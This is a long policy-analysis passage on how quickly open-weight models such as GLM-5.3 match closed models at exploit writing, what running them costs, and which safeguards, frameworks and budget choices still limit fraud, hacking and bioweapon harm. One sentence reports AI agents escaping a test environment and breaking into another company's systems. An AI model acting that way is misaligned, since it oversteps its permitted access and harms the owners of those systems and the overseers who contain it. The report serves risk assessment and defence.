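Rounding discards some detail, but at 8 bits the loss seems small. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, ran an 8-bit version of GLM-5.3's predecessor for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and got the same results that Z.ai had reported on a science test and a mathematics test. A 4-bit version loses more detail, and an assessor shouldn't assume it would do as well on a task that takes hours, where early mistakes can spoil later steps.

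GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters for any one token. This makes it faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may use a different 40 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, the computer reads 20 gigabytes per token, so a workstation with 512 gigabytes of memory that reads 800 gigabytes a second could write at most 40 tokens a second. At that speed, three million tokens, the limit for each attempt in Anthropic's study of N-day exploits, would take at least about 21 hours. One expensive desktop computer can therefore do this kind of work in principle, though slowly.

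### Renting instead of owning

Most people who want to run a model of this size would rent the hardware. Lambert guesses that running Claude Mythos would take 100 H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day, which works out to about $100 a day per chip.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so GLM-5.3 needs ten of them at 8-bit precision or five at 4-bit, which would cost $500 to $1,000 a day. GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to come close to the original Mythos at writing exploits, and it needs about a tenth of the hardware Lambert had guessed, so the cost barrier was much lower than he expected.

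Renting by the token is cheaper still for occasional use, because the hosting company spreads the cost of its chips over many customers. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens, or $0.26 if it has recently processed the same input, and $4.40 per million output tokens. Other companies can download the weights and host the model too. Like the provider of a closed model, a hosting company can watch for misuse and close accounts, but a customer who loses an account can move to a less careful host or rent chips.

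Who can run a model therefore depends on the model's size and whether they run it in private. Anyone with a decent laptop can run a small model in private, and anyone with a few dollars can use a large open-weight model through a hosting company. Running a large model in private takes an expensive workstation or several hundred dollars a day.

### How quickly small models catch up

Compression reduces the memory each parameter takes up. Developers can also get the same performance from fewer parameters by training on better data or distilling a larger model. If small models improve fast enough, work that needs a rack of chips this year may soon run on a laptop.

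Puri measured this trend with results for more than 5,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts models for download. Each model's score was its average on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For a given date, Puri took all the models that beat a certain score, ranked them by size, and recorded the size a quarter of the way up from the smallest. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell at the other four score levels Puri examined, and on each of the six tests separately.

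This is good evidence that models of a given size score higher than they used to, but weaker evidence that they are more useful. Puri acknowledges that many people suspect developers of tuning models to do well on such tests. The method could also exaggerate the trend. If hobbyists upload hundreds of variants of one successful small model, the size a quarter of the way up the ranking falls even though nobody has built a better model. The highest average score on the leaderboard was 52%, so the trend comes from models far weaker than those that write exploits.

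CAISI's assessment shows how scores can mislead. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. On a software test that CAISI built and kept private so that no developer could train on it, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. On the public SWE-bench Verified, the gap was only 12 points.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a separate estimate, from August 2025, that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the leading models within a year. This estimate also relies on general tests.

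A crude calculation gives some idea of when GLM-5.3's abilities might fit into a 30-billion-parameter model. The size has to fall by a factor of 25, which at tenfold a year takes:

log(753 / 30) / log(10) = 1.4 years

That would be around the start of 2028. The real wait could be much longer, because nobody has measured the rate for exploit writing, and some models may be too small for long tasks. It could be shorter if developers train small models specifically for hacking. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further, without making it larger, and more than doubled its score on a test of exploit writing.

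### Measuring the open-weight lag

Researchers measure the open-weight lag by giving open and closed models the same tests, finding the earliest closed model that matched the best open one, and comparing their release dates. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, did this for hacking in July 2026. Its first set of tests had 70 short tasks, some suitable for a novice with a technical background and some for an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

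The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the closed models on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the network attack. In AISI's tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

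| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking tests combined (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| All tests combined (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Index of hacking tests (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Index of general tests (Epoch AI) | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

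AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so all the models would probably do worse against a real company. AISI did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance, and says its tests probably underestimate them slightly.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But V4-Pro didn't get as far through the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models. If a model always gets stuck at the same step, no number of cheap runs will produce a success. On short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time,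 V4-Pro did save money, at 28 cents per task compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

Epoch AI's estimate for hacking comes from October 2026. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. This lag is longer than the one estimated in July, but perhaps only because the two groups count from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the finding compares today's best open-weight model with closed models from 6 to 7 months ago. Six to seven months before mid-October is about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, less than five months after that announcement.

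A lag counted back from today grows by a month every month until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then drops suddenly. An assessor should check for newer releases before relying on any of these figures. The gap between releases is more useful for planning, because it gives the time between the first sign of a dangerous capability and the day anyone can download a model that has it.

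### Why an average score can hide a jump

A lag in months also doesn't show when an open-weight model will pass the quality threshold of a particular pathway. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was about to become open-weight. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and awards points for each stage towards a complete exploit. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

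Despite its higher score of 32%, Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, a complete exploit that lets an attacker run any code they like. The best closed models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Someone who needed a working attack on Chrome would not have got one from Kimi K3.

In the network attack, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. That run matters more than the average to someone who needs only one success. If the true success rate is one in ten, seven runs give a better-than-even chance of at least one success.

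GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later and scored 54% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, compared with the 57% CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The gap means little because the scores come from different testers, and CAISI's own scores for GLM-5.2 differed by about three points between two reports in the same month. Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5 scored 78%.

### How capable GLM-5.3 is

Z.ai recognised the risk before the release. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company had trained the model to find flaws, but DeepLearning.AI's article reports that the model's skill at exploiting them grew faster than Z.ai had intended. A developer that trains a model to find flaws for defensive use may also make it better at exploiting them.

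A month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that in these tests GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. This difference could easily be due to chance.

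Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it stands to gain if customers and governments come to see a cheap open-weight rival as dangerous. Its comparison of the two companies' safeguards therefore deserves particular caution. Its finding about capability is better supported, because organisations with no model to sell have reached similar results. Le Fil IA reports that CAISI's own tests of GLM-5.3 confirmed Anthropic's conclusions. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In Epoch AI's experiment, GLM-5.3 attacked six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

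GLM-5.3 still fails at much of what an attacker might want it to do. The security company Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in other tests. Safeguards on open-weight models are generally weak, and anyone who runs a copy can remove them.

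All of these tests concern hacking, and AISI warns against using its results to draw conclusions about other abilities. The lag on general tests may be a better guide to the lag in advice on biological weapons. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had described six months earlier as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe harm. The two models could still differ greatly in biology. To find out, researchers would have to test novices who used the open-weight model, as Active Site did with closed ones.

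### Whether the release changed much

Many people expected an open-weight Mythos to be a catastrophe. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states. In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3 became available, Lambert argued that such fears had been wrong. He expected more security incidents but saw little public sign of them. He wrote that even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself, the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

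Over the rest of the month, developers disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software, and people began to call the period "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He had said the world would be "more or less fine", but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the whole industry has to change how it works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability but not disaster.

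Like the Firefox fixes, the wave of disclosures doesn't mean there was a wave of attacks. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but notes that the industry had a long history of such thefts before AI. Neither event shows that GLM-5.3 did much harm.

But the absence of known attacks is also weak evidence that it did little. When attackers run a model on their own machines, no provider has logs of what they do with it, and victims can't see which model was behind an attack. A month is a short time for attacks to appear, since WannaCry came 59 days after the patch for the flaw it used.

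Some practitioners doubt that criminals need a better way to write exploits. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, found good evidence that attackers use AI to phish, copy websites and run parts of their operations, but not that they commonly use it to create zero-days. Flaws that are years old still work well enough, so attackers have little reason to look for new ones. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that the AI-made exploits researchers had seen in real attacks were still weak, though that was before GLM-5.3. If Sanabria is right, exploit writing is not what limits most criminals, and a model that does it cheaply will change little until people patch the old flaws.

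Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that most cybercrime has no single bottleneck. Criminals break into a network, stay hidden, spread to other machines and sell what they find, and a privately run model could help with all of these. If an operation consists of ten one-day tasks, doing one of them ten times as fast saves less than a day, but doing all ten that fast saves nine days. A test of exploit writing would miss most of this benefit. The attackers' logs that Talos collected partly fit Saxe's account. Experienced criminals used models for many kinds of work, but novices got much less out of them.

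The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Lambert also expected an acceleration. They disagree mainly about its size and whether the benefits make up for it.

Those benefits are considerable. AISI notes that organisations can run an open-weight model on their own machines, without sending data to a provider, and can adapt it to particular tasks. A hospital or a power company might be unwilling or unable to send details of its systems to an AI company. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai recorded 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects with GLM-5.3. The model also compared better with Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws than at exploiting them.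 It narrowly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, but was far behind on ExploitBench. Anthropic's researchers accept that defenders can benefit too.

Someone still has to fix each flaw, and attackers can run the same search. How much a defender gains from an open-weight model also depends on what they could use before. A company that already had access to Mythos Preview gained little from GLM-5.3, while a volunteer who maintains a free program may have gained a lot. Keeping models closed also has risks. Shortly before Brockman's warning, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

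Researchers could better estimate the acceleration by comparing attacks on software that GLM-5.3 is good at attacking with attacks on software that it isn't. If attacks rose only on the first group after August 2026, the model would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to allow for closed models that improved at the same time and for attackers who switched targets.

### What a head start is worth

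Leading developers usually reach a new capability first because they spend the most on training. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explains why they keep this lead even as training gets cheaper. As chips and algorithms improve, more people can afford to train a model of a given quality (the "access effect"), but the biggest spenders can also train a better model than before (the "performance effect"). A dangerous capability will therefore tend to appear first in a few large companies and spread later.

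This gives those companies, and any government they inform, some time to prepare. In the months after April 2026, Anthropic let selected defenders use Mythos Preview to search important software for vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000. The head start can begin before the release dates used in the lag studies, because a developer can test a model internally before announcing it.

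How much a head start protects people depends on how fast they can use it. If the number of unpatched systems halves every h months, the share still exposed after a head start of L months is:

share exposed = 0.5^(L / h)

With a five-month head start, 3% of systems remain exposed if the number of exposed systems halves every month, but 75% remain if it halves once a year. The head start therefore helps much more with browsers that update themselves than with hospital equipment. The formula assumes that somebody has found and fixed the flaw on the first day, so real protection will be lower.

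In software, defenders with access to better models can stay ahead after their initial head start ends. By the time attackers could download GLM-5.3, some defenders had access to Claude Mythos 5, which could find and test attacks that GLM-5.3 could not. But an attack that needs only a fixed level of skill doesn't become harder because better models exist. If an open-weight model can one day guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it will still be able to when closed models are far more capable. Defenders would have only the months before its release to prepare, and new vaccines or detection systems can take years.

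A column in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". It urges governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That may happen, but the evidence on timing suggests there is some time to prepare. If an open-weight model takes 5 to 7 months to match a closed one, and a small model takes another 17 months to gain the same abilities, about two years pass between the first closed model and a version that runs on a laptop. For most of that time, though, anyone who can rent ten chips can already run a model with those abilities.

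## Matching safeguards to the kind of harm

A provider's safeguards protect people only until attackers can run an equally good open-weight model, which for hacking takes about five to seven months. After that, the measures that still help are those at other steps in the pathway to harm, such as opening an account, moving money or buying materials. An assessor should ask whether a safeguard suits the way the harm grows, and how much protection it still gives once attackers have the weights.

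| Measure | Where it works best | What survives if the attacker runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits, account bans, detection of coordinated use | Additive harm | Nothing on private hardware; a hosting company can still apply them |
| Strict refusal | Few answers, if it almost never fails | Little, because users can remove it |
| Vetted access | Few answers and repeated search | Nothing once the open-weight model is good enough |
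| Staged release | Repeated search, where defenders can repair things first | The repairs |
| Platform account checks | Additive harm | All of it |
| Payment delays | Fraud of any shape | All of it |
| Faster patching | Reuse of a working exploit | All of it, though more people may be attacking |
| Screening of DNA and chemical orders | Few answers | All of it, where suppliers screen |

### When a restriction is worth its cost

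Nearly every restriction also gets in the way of legitimate users. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as a product of two ratios:

value ratio = total harm from misuse / total benefit from legitimate use

targetedness = (share of misuse caught / share of legitimate use caught) × (effect on a caught misuse / effect on a caught use)

The paper's text inverts the second ratio, but its equation gives it as written here. The product of the two ratios is the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a result above 1 favours the restriction.

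Filtering out phishing does badly on this test. Suppose one in 1,000 of the emails a model writes is a phishing email that does 32 cents of harm on average (a 10% chance of a click that loses the victim $3.20), and that each legitimate email is worth 10 cents to its sender. The value ratio is then 0.0032. Suppose also that a filter blocks 26% of the phishing emails and 9% of the legitimate ones. These rates come from an early OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text and are used here only as an example of a weak filter. Multiplying the value ratio by the ratio of the two blocking rates gives about 0.009, so the filter destroys more than $100 of legitimate value for every dollar of fraud it prevents.

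Restricting help with biological weapons can be worthwhile, but only if the restriction is precise. Suppose models add $400 million a year in expected harm, as guessed earlier, and give students and scientists $9 billion a year of value. A restriction that stops half of the attacks and 1% of the legitimate use prevents $200 million of harm and costs $90 million. If it stops 5% of the legitimate use, it costs $450 million, which is more than the harm it prevents. The share of misuse caught must be measured in attacks stopped rather than requests blocked, because an attacker whose request fails can ask again.

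Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures that act later, when more is known about what someone is doing. They would restrict a capability when later measures are too weak, when the harm is very large, or when the restriction barely affects legitimate use. Later measures can work well against spam, but nothing comparable exists for a nerve agent that someone has already released. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in filtering.

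### Measures that work on volume

A rate limit alone rarely stops a campaign, but it forces the operator to spread the work across accounts. Copying the Brexit botnet takes about 4,600 posts a day for two weeks. If a provider allows 100 replies a day per account, the operator needs 47 accounts, and the provider can look for a group of accounts all writing about the same referendum.

Volume also makes a weak detector useful. Anderljung and Hazell suggest judging users by many outputs instead of one. With the same error rates as before, a filter flags an abuser's output 26% of the time and an ordinary user's 9% of the time, so a single flag is weak evidence of abuse. Over 100 outputs, an abuser gets about 26 flags and an ordinary user about nine. If the errors are independent, investigating everyone with 18 or more flags would catch 98% of abusers and only 0.3% of ordinary users.

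Wrongly catching even 0.3% of innocent users affects many people. Among a million users, 100 of them abusers, the rule would catch 98 abusers and about 3,400 innocent users, so the provider should have staff review each case before banning anyone. The rule requires 18 flagged outputs, so it cannot catch someone who needs only five answers.

Large volumes of misuse can also go unnoticed in ordinary traffic. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes attempts by rival companies to copy closed models by querying them repeatedly. One such effort against Anthropic involved more than 3 million exchanges, but OpenAI alone was reportedly handling over 2 billion queries a day in 2025. A provider has to link the accounts involved before it can use their combined volume to detect misuse.

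### Measures that work on a few answers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for severe risks, lists three claims a developer might make about malicious users. The first is that they cannot get dangerous help because the model refuses, even under attack. The second is that monitoring will catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. The third is that the people with access will not misuse it.

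Monitoring is weakest where harm comes from a few answers, since the person may have what they need before anyone reviews the conversation. It can still help if the project takes months, because the provider can alert the police in the meantime. For such harms, refusal has to be close to perfect, because repeated attempts quickly get past even a safeguard that blocks 99% of them. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* includes an illustrative standard for a test of dangerous biology questions, under which a model must respond safely at least 80% of the time, and 40% of the time against a typical set of attacks. Blocking 40% of scam messages would be a real gain, but blocking the same share of requests in a weapons project might only slow it down. Meta adds that it may demand more where the risk is higher.

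Vetted access avoids this problem by checking the person instead of the request. It burdens legitimate users more, but a provider can reduce that burden with an approval process, as Anderljung and Hazell propose for researchers who need to study toxins. Staged release gives vetted defenders the model first. This head start is most useful for software and least useful for weapons advice.

To justify releasing a capable model, a developer can write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, distinguishes an inability case, that the model cannot give dangerous help, from a control case, that safeguards prevent the misuse of a model that can. The example by Clymer and colleagues is of the control type. It turns the effort that testers spend on getting past safeguards into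 an estimate of risk, using two relations:

chance of success after t days of work and E days spent on safeguards = chance after t days with an unprotected model

uplift = risk with the protected model − risk with no model

The paper gives the chance of success with an unprotected model for the no-model case. This is apparently a mistake, because under its definitions the figure should be the chance of success without any AI.

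Suppose novices make ten attempts a year, each lasting 80 days, and each success does $1 billion of damage. Suppose each day of work adds 0.01 percentage points to an attempt's chance of success with an unprotected model, and 0.002 points without a model. The expected damage per year is $80 million with the model and $16 million without it, so the model adds $64 million.

Safeguards that add half a day to each answer reduce the uplift more when the project needs more answers. If the 80 days of work depend on 100 answers, the project takes 130 days, and a novice who stops after 80 days has done only 49 days' worth. The model then adds $33 million, 48% less than without the safeguards. If the work depends on only five answers, the project takes 82.5 days and the model still adds almost $62 million, a reduction of 4%.

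This is why the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause harm. It also covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Many biosecurity experts worry more about trained scientists. The developer in their example keeps testing after release and promises to correct any rise in risk within a month, which is too late to stop an attack that takes a week. With an open-weight model, E falls to almost zero, so risk can be reduced only by limiting the damage per success or lowering the chance of success at the steps that involve no AI.

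### Controls outside the model

Rescorla argues that policy must focus on the later effects of misuse, because sophisticated users can already choose an open-weight model. For disinformation and fraud, that means intervening where attackers reach their victims. Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025 and disabled over 10.9 million accounts linked to organised fraud, according to Itdaily's *Meta deploys AI in the fight against online scams*. These totals are large, but they don't measure how many scams got through.

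Identity checks act earlier. The Record reports that Meta wants verified advertisers to provide 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. Meeting that target could still leave many small advertisers unverified, including scammers, because the remaining 10% of revenue could be spread among a large number of them. Scammers can also move between companies, so it helps if the companies act together. In March 2026, Meta joined ten other companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Match Group, in a voluntary accord against online scams (Meta, 2026).

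Account checks are less effective against a single convincing fake. Publishers can attach a cryptographic record of where a genuine photo or video came from, which Rescorla considers the most practical response to AI disinformation. But few devices create these records and many apps strip them out, so a missing record doesn't yet prove that a photo or video is fake. For cloned voices, Rescorla recommends more authentication of phone numbers and callers, but warns that scammers succeed by persuading people to act outside normal channels.

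A payment delay works even when the imitation is perfect, because it reduces the harm per success instead of the number of successes. If Arup's bank had held the first large payment to each new recipient for a day, the employee's colleagues would have had a day to notice. A delay also gives banks time to find money mules. It cannot recall cryptocurrency that a victim has already sent, but it can help if the victim first has to move money from a bank to buy it. Delays also hold up urgent, legitimate payments, so a bank would do best to delay only large or unusual payments.

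Faster patching limits how long an exploit stays useful, whichever model wrote it. Rescorla would prioritize hospitals, transport, power and water, along with widely used free software whose maintainers have little money. A more ambitious option is to have AI rewrite old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of memory errors. Developers recently used an Anthropic model to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, into such a language in less than two weeks. That much new code is hard to review, so it is still unclear whether such rewrites make software safer.

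Rescorla expects defence against biological and chemical weapons to happen largely in the physical world, through limits on raw materials, checks on orders for dangerous substances, and ordinary police and intelligence work. Anderljung and Hazell similarly think such controls probably matter more than restrictions on AI models that can design toxins. Screening an order also gives the police a name and address, which blocking a question to a chatbot may not. However, any supplier that doesn't screen orders weakens protection for everyone, so getting the last few suppliers to screen may matter more than getting the first.

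### What compute controls can reach

Compute controls act at three points: when a developer trains a model, when a company exports chips and when a customer rents them.

Training thresholds select models for extra scrutiny based on how much computation was used to train them. Meta's framework covers any model trained with at least 10^26 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^23, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Models of that size can already write posts and phishing emails. Even GLM-5.3, which uses 40 billion parameters per token, would need only about 7 × 10^24 operations if Z.ai trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess. On that estimate, a threshold of 10^26 would miss GLM-5.3, which broke into six versions of Firefox. Meta's framework partly avoids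 this problem by also covering models likely to be unusually capable in a risk area, regardless of how much computation their training used.

A threshold can affect weapons advice and exploit writing when the capability first appears, usually in a very large model, but not after smaller models gain the same capability. It has almost no effect on fraud or disinformation.

Export controls suit a government that cannot intervene later. Anderljung and Hazell explain that the US imposed its October 2022 controls because officials expected China to use the chips for surveillance and other abuses, and had little hope of stopping those abuses once the chips arrived. A chip shortage can limit mass surveillance, but the other pathways need far less computing. One of the most demanding is running 10,000 conversational agents, priced earlier at $1.75 million a year, which rents only about 100 chips at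 $2 an hour. Export controls may also delay the training of capable open-weight models in China, but Z.ai still released GLM-5.3 less than four years after the controls began.

Customer checks by cloud companies could cover somewhat more cases, because they link rented chips to a named customer. Anderljung and Hazell say many companies probably already checked customers against a US list of restricted organisations as of 2023, and suggest that stricter assurances could apply to those who rent more. That approach would fit the case of a state-backed influence operation using 100 chips. But someone who rents ten chips to write one exploit looks like any other small customer, and a lower limit would catch many legitimate users, as Puri's comparison with academic and business workloads shows. In such a case, the check would mainly help investigators after an attack, and it would not affect a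 fraudster who uses a laptop and rents no chips.

### How developers classify these harms

OpenAI, Google and Meta each publish a framework setting out which dangers can delay a release. The frameworks differ most on harms that grow with the volume of use.

| Document | Manipulation or persuasion | Large-scale fraud |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Removed | No category of its own |
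| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Included, approach still exploratory | No category of its own |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Included, level still exploratory | No category of its own |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | No category | Included under cybersecurity |

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a risk qualifies for close tracking if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the highest level of hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra.

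OpenAI says it removed persuasion because persuasion does not meet these criteria, but it does not specify which one. It may well be the last, since a campaign usually works slowly and others can answer it. OpenAI also argues that many of the problems need solutions across society. It now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

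A year later, OpenAI returned to persuasion in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian law. It lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address this harm better than testing beforehand, which fits a harm that builds up over many outputs. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation of its approach.

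The legal document's definition of severe harm includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A million separate frauds of $39,000 each would not meet that threshold, although together they would cost $39 billion.

Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) to track models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically (Google DeepMind, 2026). In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the level applies when such changes, in high-stakes settings, could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google recommends the same security for model weights at this level as for its weapons and hacking levels, but its reasons differ. It argues against stronger security for manipulation because the harm is slower and society can defend itself. For hacking, it argues that automated defences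 can respond. For weapons, it concedes that some defences are hard to build, but expects the people who would gain most from the model to be poor at stealing it.

Meta's four criteria closely resemble OpenAI's but do not require a risk to be measurable. Meta nevertheless includes scams that cause "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". It reasons that AI could automate the steps that now need people, from finding and courting victims to running tens of thousands of accounts and laundering the money, at much lower cost. This matches the evidence from the scam compounds, where labour was the main expense. Including scams fits less well with Meta's requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because fraud losses build up one victim at a time and banks can reverse some of them. Meta leaves gradual harms, presumably including manipulation, to its other safety processes.

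OpenAI's tracking of hacking also covers volume, since a model can reach its "High" level by removing the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up their operations. So none of the companies sorts harms strictly by whether they require scale or can result from a single query.

Open-weight releases by other developers can weaken these frameworks. Google considers whether a similar public model has weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add less risk. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It also promises to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer.

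### Dividing one budget

Suppose a government agency has $100 million a year to spend on AI-enabled fraud and AI-assisted biological attacks. It assumes that AI adds $900 million a year to fraud losses, close to the AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025, and that every $50 million spent on account checks and payment delays halves what remains:

fraud prevented = $900 million × (1 − 0.5^(spending / $50 million))

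For weapons, the agency starts from the guess of $400 million in extra expected harm. To reduce that harm, the agency would pay for screening DNA orders. It assumes that screening prevents no harm until nearly all suppliers take part, which would cost $40 million, and that screening then prevents 75% of the harm.

| Fraud budget | Weapons budget | Fraud prevented | Weapons harm prevented | Total |
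|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | $675 million | $0 | $675 million |
| $80 million | $20 million | $603 million | $0 | $603 million |
| $60 million | $40 million | $508 million | $300 million | $808 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | $450 million | $300 million | $750 million |

The best choice is to pay for the screening in full and spend the rest on fraud. A small contribution to screening is the worst choice because partial protection reduces fraud somewhat but, on these assumptions, does nothing to stop someone who needs only one order to go through. If the budget were only $40 million, the agency should spend it all on fraud, which would prevent $383 million of harm compared with $300 million.

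Other assumptions change the answer as well.

| Assumption changed | All on fraud | $60 million on fraud, $40 million on weapons |
|---|---|---|
| None | $675 million | $808 million |
| One serious attack attempt every ten years instead of every year | $675 million | $538 million |
| A model makes success in the laboratory 2.62 times as likely, not 1.4 | $675 million | $1.7 billion |
| AI adds $6.3 billion to fraud, the Consumer Federation of America's estimate of AI-enabled losses | $4.7 billion | $3.9 billion |
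| The weapons money pays for a closed model's refusals, and an equally good open-weight model exists | $675 million | $508 million |

Moving $40 million from fraud safeguards to weapons safeguards gives up $167 million in prevented fraud, so the move is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $167 million in weapons harm. With the other assumptions unchanged, serious attempts would have to happen at least once every 1.8 years.

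The calculation also leaves out attackers and fraudsters who don't use AI, though both measures would work against them too. Including them raises the expected harm from biological attacks to $1.4 billion a year, of which screening would prevent $1.05 billion. It also raises fraud losses to $17.7 billion, the amount reported to the FBI. If $50 million could halve even that much fraud, the agency should spend its whole budget on fraud. If halving it took $500 million, which seems more realistic, moving $40 million to screening would give up about $880 million of fraud prevention. That is less than the $1.05 billion screening would prevent, so screening would again be worth funding.
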